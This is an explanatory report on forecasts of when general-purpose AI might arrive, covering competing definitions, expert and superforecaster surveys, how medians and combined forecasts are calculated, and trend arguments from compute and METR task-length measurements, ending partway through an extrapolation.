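# Whether general-purpose AI will arrive within forty years, and how to agree in advance on what would settle the question

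## What it means to expect a general-purpose AI within forty years

In this report, general-purpose AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means an AI system able to do nearly the whole range of human intellectual work. Researchers, investors and governments disagree about when such a system will exist, and some people doubt that it ever will. One form of the disagreement is about whether to expect it within forty years. Official documents sometimes use the same name for much weaker systems. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) applies "general-purpose AI" to the systems of its day, which most experts agreed could not yet do useful household work through a robot.

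A well-known version of the claim comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2021 *AI Timelines*, which put the chance of "transformative AI" at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% "within 40 years (by 2060)" and about two thirds by 2100. The figures are Karnofsky's personal judgement, based on technical reports. Many of those reports came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he was then co-chief executive.

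A forecast that general-purpose AI will arrive within forty years combines a description of what will arrive, a deadline and a degree of belief. Many forecasts lack at least one of these. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the list of predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" but, as Lee points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), didn't define it. Benaich grades each year's predictions a year later, so in autumn 2027 someone will have to decide what the phrase meant.

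Karnofsky's deadlines and percentages are clear enough, but the event being forecast is loosely defined. "Transformative AI" there means AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", and two people could watch the same system at work in 2060 and disagree about whether that had happened. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* applies the same percentages to a more precise target, systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

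### What would count as arrival

Two widely quoted definitions come from one survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey asked AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked separately about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions exclude work where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

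The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of specialists and skilled forecasters, uses a narrower and more exact definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The human standard is fixed at 2025 levels, which is sensible because professionals who work with AI also improve, so a standard based on current workers would keep rising. However, a footnote in the same publication gives a different standard, describing the target as beating "the top human performance".

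One definition that includes robotics comes from a question Barnett (2020) opened on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Manifold, a rival site, reprints the criteria in its copy of the question. A single unified system must pass a two-hour conversation test against judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, score highly on a broad set of knowledge questions, and solve at least 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car.

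A system that proves famous theorems but cannot fold laundry would count as general-purpose AI under some of these definitions but not others. The same is true of a system that can do a job no firm has yet given it.

| Definition | Proves famous theorems, cannot fold laundry | Can do a job no firm has given it |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Fails: laundry is a task | Counts |
| Full automation of labour | Fails: some people fold laundry for a living | Counts, on the wording |
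| LEAP's AGI | Laundry is irrelevant; the system still needs 90% of the non-physical tasks in every such occupation | Counts if the system is on sale and most panellists agree |
| Metaculus's general AI | Laundry and theorems are both irrelevant; the system fails if it cannot build the model car | Counts after a demonstration, a credible statement by the developer or a committee's vote |

The laundry case matters because experts once expected machines to fold laundry before they could do advanced mathematics. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave laundry-folding at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. They expected it to take 22 years to reach even odds of machines proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and 27 years for solving a long-standing problem like the Millennium Prize problems. Someone who expects progress in that order has little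 reason to say what happens if the mathematics comes first. Under HLMI, a machine that had taken over all the work in science, law and medicine that can be done on paper would still not qualify if hotel laundries needed human workers.

People disagree about how much the physical clause delays arrival. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an essay on automating physical labour, argues that an AGI able to do remote work could probably operate robots too, and that building suitable machines in large numbers would take only a few years once people knew what to build. If so, AI would meet the definitions that include robotics soon after those that don't. Today's factories give this argument little direct support, because the large majority of deployed industrial robots follow scripted routines or have a person steering them, according to Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026). But the essay's argument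 is about what a much better controller could do with new robots.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages: a capability exists, it enters widely used products, and it measurably changes the economy or society. The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption, though software spreads faster than wiring. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

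Careful readers still confuse the stages. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which Grace and colleagues had told respondents to leave out. Sarma and colleagues also define HLMI as the ability to do most professions as well as a typical human, a much lower bar that an earlier survey had set for the same term.

Forecasts depend a lot on how the question is worded. Researchers' median date for full automation of labour was about seventy years later than their median for HLMI, although a machine that can do every task would seem able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suggest that the series of questions about particular jobs may have changed people's expectations, or that respondents counted physical work in one question and not the other, or considered adoption despite the instruction. Hadshar describes a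 similar discrepancy between a 2022 forecasting tournament and a follow-up survey. In the tournament, the median superforecaster (a person with a measured record of accuracy in such tournaments) expected a system to pass a four-part test much like Metaculus's, without the robotics, by 2060. In the survey, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that AI able to cheaply substitute for all human labour, or transform the economy as deeply, would exist by 2070. The two groups of respondents were not identical, but the difference is too large for that alone to explain.

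The idea of AGI can still be useful. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares it to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can sensibly plan to walk through the cloud, even though nobody can say at which step they entered it. The vagueness does little harm while AGI is far off, but considerably more when it is close. Ord thinks AI has already reached the blurry boundary, and mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* that argued the leading systems of the day should count as AGI. He would set the bar somewhat higher.

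### What a 50% chance by a date says

A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of general-purpose AI by 2060 thinks it is as likely to arrive by then as not. This makes 2060 the forecaster's median date. The forecaster may well think arrival in any particular year, including 2060, is very unlikely, so the median date is not a predicted year of arrival.

The yearly chance of arrival gives another way to see this. Call it p: the probability that the system arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Suppose p never changes. The chance of getting through one year without arrival is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through forty such years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself forty times. For an even chance of arrival, that product must equal one half:

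(1 − p)^40 = 0.5, so p = 1 − 0.5^(1/40) ≈ 0.017

If general-purpose AI has a steady chance of about 1.7% of arriving each year, it has a 50% chance of arriving within forty years. Adding 1.7% forty times gives 68%, which is too high because each year's chance applies only if the AI has not already arrived. At that rate, the odds against arrival in any single year are nearly sixty to one.

By the same arithmetic, the spread around a median can be wide. If the yearly chance stays at that level, the probability of arrival reaches 10% after about six years and 90% only after about 133. "Forty years" is therefore a poor summary of a forecast with a range from the early 2030s to the second half of the next century.

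Karnofsky's figures imply an annual chance that rises and then falls. Reading "more than 10%" as exactly 10%, the chance is about 0.7% a year up to 2036, about 2.4% a year from then to 2060, and about 1% a year for the rest of the century. This pattern reflects the view that AGI is most likely to arrive in the middle decades, and that if it doesn't, the problem was probably harder than it looked. A report that Karnofsky summarises gives a much lower baseline, using almost nothing except how long people have tried to build AGI, how much effort they have put in, and their lack of success so far. Its best guess was 13% by 2060, or roughly 0.36% a year. The case for Karnofsky's 50% by 2060 over this 13% has to rest on evidence about AI itself.

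Some published medians are also conditional. LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, which they thought 80% likely. Their answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), with the unconditional median some years later. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers, but quoting "2050" without the condition makes the panel sound more confident than it was.

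People with early median dates can be very unsure too. Forethought's essay reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent advocate of short timelines, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The single most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 10% and 90% points were 2027 and beyond 2050. Ord objects that "four years" would lead almost anyone to picture three to five. Such forecasts also change quickly. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human team in the world working without AI. This is yet another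 target, and reaching it would not by itself satisfy any of the four definitions in the table.

### Could arrive, will probably arrive, worth allowing for

In conversation, "AGI within forty years" can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that it could happen, meaning nothing known rules it out. Someone who puts the chance at 5% can agree with this, and only an argument that AGI by then is impossible, or nearly so, would refute it.

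Saying that general-purpose AI will probably arrive by a given date means giving it a probability above one half. Karnofsky's estimate of about 50% by 2060 is not quite high enough, but his estimate for 2100 is. Two people who put the probability at 40% and 60% would give opposite answers to "will it probably happen?" even though they hardly disagree about the world.

The remaining claim is a practical one, that a sensible planner should allow for general-purpose AI within forty years. Whether to do so depends on the size of the consequences and the time needed to prepare, as well as on the probability. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor cannot carry on as usual just because the experts also think it credible that the volcano won't erupt. Sarma and colleagues compare this to the work of defence planners, who prepare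 for plausible and grave contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. On this reading, the important number in Karnofsky's statement is the smallest one, more than 10% by 2036.

Karnofsky sets out a reasonable reply, which is that the claim is wild, that the circle of people who discuss it is small and like-minded, and that it would be wiser to wait for a mature field of experts. Karnofsky concedes the point about the small circle but answers that such a field may not form in time. This answer justifies cheap precautions better than expensive ones. Many people believe that their own cause has enormous stakes, most of them must be wrong, and a planner who spent heavily to guard against every plausible catastrophe would soon run out of money. Two officials who accept the same AI forecast can still disagree about costs and priorities.

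### Forty years from when

The deadline implied by "within forty years" depends on when the prediction is made. A prediction made in December 2026 expires in December 2066. If the speaker renews it in 2036, the deadline moves to 2076, and if they renew it every year, the deadline is always forty years away. Some evidence suggests that forecasters have done much the same. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon", a tendency to place AGI some 15 to 25 years away regardless of when the forecast is made, though the finding rests on a limited set of predictions.

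A forecast that says "within forty years" should also state the year in which that period ends. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked participants whether AGI would arise "within the next 50 years", Hadshar had to convert the phrase to "by the end of 2072" before anyone could compare it with other forecasts. Karnofsky included the year in the forecast itself, by putting 2060 in brackets.

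A forecaster can keep predicting general-purpose AI "within forty years" in good faith as the years pass. Someone who believes the chance of arrival is a constant 1.7% a year should say "50% within forty years" in 2026 and, if it hasn't arrived, say the same in 2046. But their forecast for a fixed date should fall. In 2046 only twenty years remain before 2066, so the same yearly chance gives a 29% chance of arrival by 2066, down from 50%. A forecaster who still says 50% by 2066 has doubled the yearly chance to about 3.4% and should be able to name the evidence for doing so.

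## What researchers, forecasters and the public expect

Most surveys of AI researchers since the early 2010s have put the date for even odds of human-level machine intelligence less than forty years away. In the largest survey, however, that date was 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about occupations. Whether experts expect general-purpose AI within forty years therefore depends heavily on who answered and how the question was worded, and to a lesser extent on how thousands of answers were combined into one date.

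### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported one of the earliest surveys still quoted. In 2012 and 2013 they collected 170 answers from conference audiences, members of a Greek AI association and highly cited authors. The median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) around 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075. HLMI here only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person. One of the conferences was about AGI, and its attendees were presumably more inclined than other computer scientists to expect it.

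AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, began its own survey series in 2016, using the much stricter definition of HLMI given earlier. It surveys people who have published at major machine-learning conferences. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the second survey kept almost all the questions from the first, and the third also kept nearly all of them, so the series is the best record of how researchers' views have changed. A 2019 survey by another team is much harder to compare because it used a different definition of HLMI.

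The forecast date barely moved at first. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave a combined forecast of 2059, which a later paper adjusted to 2060, against 2061 in the 2016 survey. The predicted wait fell from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had simply passed between the surveys. In the next survey, little more than a year later, the date came forward by thirteen years, to 2047. ChatGPT appeared between those two surveys and is the obvious explanation, but AI Impacts also widened its pool from two publication venues to six, so a different mix of respondents could account for part of the change. Such a large, rapid shift may be a sensible response to surprising news, but it also suggests that the earlier date had little basis.

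| Survey | Respondents | Target | Even odds by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | HLMI, lower bar | 2040–2050 | 27–38 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | HLMI | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | HLMI | 2060 | 38 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | 93 |

Only the 2016 survey puts HLMI more than forty years away, and only slightly more. The 2023 survey puts full automation of labour well over forty years away.

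AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results 21 months later, in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The paper's full title ends "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so forecasts seem to have kept moving earlier. But the respondents answered before seeing any of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

### The 2026 panel of experts and superforecasters

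More recent forecasts come from LEAP, the panel of specialists and skilled forecasters whose definition of AGI appeared earlier. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely AGI was before 2100, and when they would expect it if it did arrive by then. The median expert put the chance at 80%. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance of arrival at 80%, and their median date, on the same assumption, was 2047.

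Forty years from the survey is 2066, so the last of the experts' dates comes within a year of the deadline at issue here. The chance of arrival by 2065 is the chance of arrival this century multiplied by the chance that, if AGI comes this century, it comes by 2065:

0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

The panel's experts therefore gave AGI roughly a 60% chance of arriving within forty years. Half of the remaining 40% is for the years from 2065 to 2100, and half is for later or never. The same method gives a 20% chance by 2039. The unconditional median is the date when the experts' conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.50 divided by 0.80). That is halfway between their 50% for 2050 and their 75% for 2065, so if the probability builds up evenly between those years, the median falls in about 2057.

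These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. For example, the first person on a panel of three might give a 99% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a 75% chance that it comes by 2065. The second might give 80% and 95%, and the third 40% and 30%. The medians are 80% and 75%, as on the real panel. Multiplying each person's two answers gives 74%, 76% and 12%, with a median of 74%. Three other people could answer 80% and 40%, 50% and 75%, and 95% and 95%. The medians of their answers are also 80% and 75%, but the median of the individual products is 38%.

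The error disappears if the panel members rank in the same order on both questions, because the same person is in the middle each time. The real panel is probably closer to this case than to the invented ones, since someone who is confident of AGI this century is likely to expect it fairly early. So 60% is a reasonable estimate, though the individual answers would give a better one.

Another complication is that the panel's own vote decides whether AGI has arrived, so members were forecasting what a majority of panellists would agree. Reports can easily miss this distinction. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel's first results, critics pointed out that the institute had presented a forecast of panellists' opinions as a plain probability. The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would judge, by 2030, that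 a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. This figure is a predicted share of votes, and an expert could give it while being certain that those panellists would be wrong. The AGI question does ask for a probability, specifically the probability that a majority of panellists will judge that AGI has arrived.

Superforecasters seem to expect general-purpose AI much sooner than they did in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar analysed. Their median date was 2060 then and is 2047 now, but the new figure assumes arrival before 2100 and uses a different definition, so the like-for-like change is probably smaller than thirteen years. The 13% chance by 2070 in the follow-up survey is a better guide to how sceptical some of these forecasters were about AI transforming the economy.

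Crowd forecasts and models tend to give earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events, had central estimates in the 2030s, as did models that project from trends in computing power and investment. The two sources are not fully independent, because traders can read the models' projections.

The panel's figures are more than six months old. As recently as August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of his group, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast to 2027 after the evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at one leading company. The group is small, has a long-standing interest in short timelines and forecasts something narrower than AGI, so its change of view does not mean the panel would change its own.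 But the spring panellists did not have METR's estimate when they answered.

### The general public

LEAP also surveys a sample of the general public, who expect AI capabilities to advance much more slowly than experts and superforecasters do. One question concerned METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures the length of software tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

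The same groups hardly differed on the near future. When the survey opened, AI could complete tasks of 1.5 hours at that success rate. For the end of 2026, the public forecast 3 hours, experts 3.4 and superforecasters 3.5. The public's two medians imply that the time horizon would double in about eight months, then take roughly another ten years to grow from three hours to eight, less than one and a half further doublings. Few respondents are likely to have intended that slowdown. They more likely stayed close to the starting figure in the question, then chose a year that reflected a general sense of "some way off". Three days before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes, already above the public's forecast for the end of 2026.

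The public's views have also been slower to change. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ranking devised by forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes comparable to the rise of humans.

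| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The scale measures impact and doesn't directly measure when AGI will arrive. It shows which groups were revising their views and how small the average revision was. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, about three quarters stayed within one level of their first forecast. Fifteen per cent moved up by more than a level and 11% moved down by more than a level, so the average rise is the net result of shifts in both directions.

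In the spring 2026 answers, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. Their AGI answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is an average and the second is a product of medians, but it suggests that some experts think AI could matter as much as agriculture did without ever meeting the panel's definition of AGI. In their view, the date AGI arrives would be a poor guide to when AI's large effects begin.

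A more recent poll, reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), compared the views of US adults with those of staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the research. By 2030, 39% of US adults and 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery. The gap was wider in relative terms when people were asked about their own jobs. More than half of staff thought AI could handle at least four fifths of their current work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers.

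Two in five is a high figure for a public often described as dismissive of AI. It is also hard to reconcile with the 5%, unless people find it easier to imagine a machine making a great discovery than doing their own jobs. Much of the explanation may be that many jobs involve physical work. A nurse or an electrician can expect brilliant science from AI by 2030 and still see no machine that could take over a shift, whereas most of the work at an AI company is done on a screen.

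Experience with AI at work differs too. Among US adults who use AI in their jobs, 26% said that a task well suited to AI takes a quarter of the time or less with its help, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Staff may therefore be extrapolating from a larger change they have already seen. But they also chose to work at a company founded on the expectation of powerful AI, and their employer profits if others share that expectation. The poll cannot show how much their expectations come from what they know and how much from the beliefs that drew them to the company.

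### How wording changes the date

The 69-year gap between HLMI in 2047 and full automation of labour in 2116 is the clearest wording effect in this literature. Both dates come from one survey in one month, so neither news nor a change of sample can explain the gap. Grace and colleagues offer explanations, covered in the section on definitions, but could not confirm any of them. They suggest that thinking about particular jobs changes people's expectations. The American poll is consistent with this, since its respondents were also far more cautious about an occupation they knew than about an abstract achievement.

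The gap is much smaller at the early end. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037. Planners worried about early arrival would therefore get a fairly similar warning from either question, even though the two questions give opposite answers on whether general-purpose AI will probably arrive within forty years.

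Stricter definitions do not reliably produce later dates. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that HLMI is a very high bar. LEAP's AGI is less demanding on physical work, success rate and cost, yet the panel's experts gave it an overall median date about ten years later than the HLMI respondents gave HLMI, even though the panel answered two and a half years after those respondents, when AI was much stronger.

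Some details of the questions push in that direction. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", which takes wars, collapses and perhaps bans out of the forecast. HLMI also only has to be feasible, while LEAP's AGI has to be on sale. That difference could matter a good deal, because a system kept for internal use could exist for some time before it counted as AGI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, reports that 17 of them expected companies or governments increasingly to keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Still, these details seem unlikely to outweigh physical work and two and a half years of progress, so much of the difference probably comes from who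 answered and how the organisers combined the answers.

Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for probabilities or years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used both versions. Some respondents received a list of years and gave a probability for each, while others received probabilities and gave the year by which each would be reached. Logically, both versions ask for the same curve, but people who give probabilities tend to make later forecasts than people who give years. Perhaps being asked for a year leads people to assume that the event will happen.

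### Who answers

Researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences have shown that they can do AI research, but forecasting the field thirty years ahead is a different skill. Superforecasters have measured track records, but mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a year or two. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous eighteen months superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress more than AI experts had. That may be one reason superforecasters on LEAP revised their views about twice as far as the experts did.

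Experts' views also vary with where they work. In the 2025 interviews, academics were more sceptical than staff at leading AI companies about explosive growth, in which AI takes over AI research and each generation of systems builds the next one faster. Both groups accepted that such a loop was possible. The interviews covered only 25 hand-picked people, so they cannot show how large the divide is across the field, but the date a survey produces would presumably depend on which group it mainly sampled.

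People who care about a topic are more likely to fill in a long questionnaire about it. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes a badly skewed sample less likely. But the check could only compare groups that the organisers could identify. If, among researchers with the same recorded characteristics, those who already think about AGI were more likely to reply, the check would not detect it.

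### From thousands of answers to one date

The year 2047 is calculated from the survey responses and may not appear in any of the 2,778 researchers' answers. Each person who answered the timing question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that turning those answers into a published curve takes judgement at two steps, first in fitting a continuous curve to each person's three points and then in combining the curves.

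AI Impacts fitted gamma distributions to 1,714 responses about HLMI. A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, which is usually too few for its curve to pass exactly through three points. The curve also always approaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view of someone who thinks there is a real chance that HLMI will never exist.

The choice of curve matters most for people who expect a long wait. Suppose a respondent gives a 20% chance within fifty years, and the analyst has to estimate when the chance reaches 50%. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, that takes about 155 years. If the yearly chance starts near zero and grows steadily, it takes about 88 years. Both curves fit the respondent's answer, so the 67-year difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice. Three answers constrain the curve better than one, but a date as remote as 2116 probably still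 depends a good deal on extrapolation.

The forecast also depends on how the individual curves are combined. If three forecasters each assume a constant yearly chance of arrival, with median dates 10, 40 and 200 years away, the average of those dates is 83 years away and the middle one is 40. AI Impacts instead averages the forecasters' probabilities of arrival by each year and finds when the combined curve reaches 50%, which in this example is after 36 years.

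Averaging also gives very early and very late arrival more weight than the middle forecaster does. The middle forecaster gives a 16% chance of arrival within ten years, but the average of the three is 23% because the forecaster who expects it soonest raises it. For a hundred years, the middle forecaster gives 82%, but the average is 71% because the one who expects it latest lowers it. Similarly, the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 in the 2023 survey could have come mostly from a minority who expected HLMI very soon, and the typical respondent may have given a good deal less. LEAP instead reports the median answer to each question, which limits the influence of extreme answers.

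### Disagreement and uncertainty

A wide spread in a group's combined forecast can arise in two ways. Each member may be unsure, or the members may be confident of different things. For a forecast of a date, the two parts add up exactly when analysts measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's mean dates

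*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a 2025 paper on the panel's earlier questions, estimates that the two parts each account for about half of the total variance. If the same held for a forecast of AGI with an overall standard deviation of twenty years, each part would have a standard deviation of about fourteen years. The split for the AGI question could well be different.

An average forecast such as "60% by 2065" can reflect either shared uncertainty or disagreement. The average is 60% if every member of a panel gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by then, but also if six in ten are sure it will and the other four are sure it won't. In the first case, the members agree and can only wait for more evidence. In the second, at least four in ten are badly wrong, and the panel would benefit from finding out which nearer events the two sides expect to turn out differently.

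## The argument from continuing progress

Most people who expect general-purpose AI within forty years are extending a trend. AI has improved at a measurable rate for years, and they see no reason for it to stop short of human ability. The argument needs four premises:

1. AI's ability has risen steadily on some measure.
2. The inputs behind the rise, such as computing power and research effort, can keep growing.
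3. The measure, carried far enough, amounts to general ability.
4. Nothing stops the process first.

If each premise had an 85% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 52%, close to Karnofsky's figure for 2060. General-purpose AI could also arrive even if one premise were false, for example through an unexpected discovery, so someone who accepted those numbers should treat 52% as a minimum.

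### From hardware to training compute

Early versions of the argument were based on computers' processing power rather than their abilities. In the late 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with programs that did similar visual work, and estimated that the brain performs about 100 trillion instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. A high-end graphics card now does roughly that many arithmetic operations a second, so his hardware forecast has held up better than the dates Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky gave in the 1960s for human-level AI. But hardware with the brain's processing power is no use without suitable software.

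The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further in the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* lays out the book's central calculation. Kurzweil expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10^17 computations per second and the world would spend about $10^12 a year on computing. Each year's new hardware would then perform 10^26 computations per second, which was also Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, a year's new hardware would have a billion times that capacity, so Kurzweil dated the "singularity", a profound break in human affairs, to 2045.

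Nothing in the calculation justifies placing the break at a billion times human capacity rather than at parity, more than a decade earlier. Kurzweil accepted that hardware was not enough and expected the software to come from studying the brain, because brain scanning was also improving exponentially. As AI Impacts points out, the book never uses that improvement to estimate when the software would arrive, so readers cannot tell whether it would be ready when the hardware was.

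In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used biology to set low and high estimates of the computation needed to train a transformative AI system. Her low "biological anchor" was 10^24 operations, the total for a brain doing 10^15 operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Her high anchor, about 10^41 operations, covered all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history that produced humans. For several anchors in between, she assumed a neural network roughly as powerful as a brain and used experience in machine learning to estimate how much training it would need. She weighted the anchors, then projected when a developer could afford the computation as chips got cheaper, algorithms became more efficient and budgets grew. She estimated a 50% chance that this would happen by around 2050.

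The anchors span seventeen orders of magnitude, so the result depends heavily on the weights given to them, which are a matter of judgement. Developers passed 10^24 operations years ago without producing transformative AI, which counts against the lowest anchor but is only weak evidence about the others. Cotra later moved to earlier dates, and by 2022 put the odds of transformative AI at 35% by 2036 and 50% by 2040, according to Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI*. One reason was that Cotra had come to think a less capable system might be enough if it could automate AI research, since it could help to build whatever was still missing.

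### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

Computing power is an input, so its growth is a more reliable guide to what developers are spending than to what they are getting in return. Since 2025, trend arguments have mostly used a measure of output called the time horizon, introduced in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts to get each task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success to task length, and finds the length at which predicted success is 50% or 80%.

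On this curve, the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. If h is the 50% horizon, t is the length of a task and β is the steepness of the curve:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). If β is 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

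An agent has a 50% horizon of two hours if it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The agent usually finishes much faster than people do, and its chance of success varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

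The horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, and the growth has recently sped up. METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days when it enlarged its set of tasks in January. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated 185 days for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the enlarged set, gives a recent rate of tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Even people who follow the trend closely have underestimated it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that the 50% horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of 2026. A month after that forecast, a new model had already reached about twelve hours.

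The trend's weakness is that METR has few long tasks. Of the 31 longest in the enlarged set, only five have lengths measured by timing people, and METR estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes an earlier version on similar grounds. Just 14 tasks in that version covered the range that mattered for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's measured horizon considerably. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

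These problems affect the length of the time horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis, including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. That could change the doubling time, but it has not been tested.

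Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. Some of the growth in time horizons between two and thirty minutes required little improvement in ability. But the leading models had passed that range by 2025, so this cannot explain the fast growth since then.

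### Carrying the line forward

METR's May 2026 reading of 3.1 hours at 80% success gives a starting point for a simple extrapolation. A task of 2,000 hours is about a year's work for one person. The number of doublings between the two is:

log₂(2,000 / 3.1) ≈ 9.3

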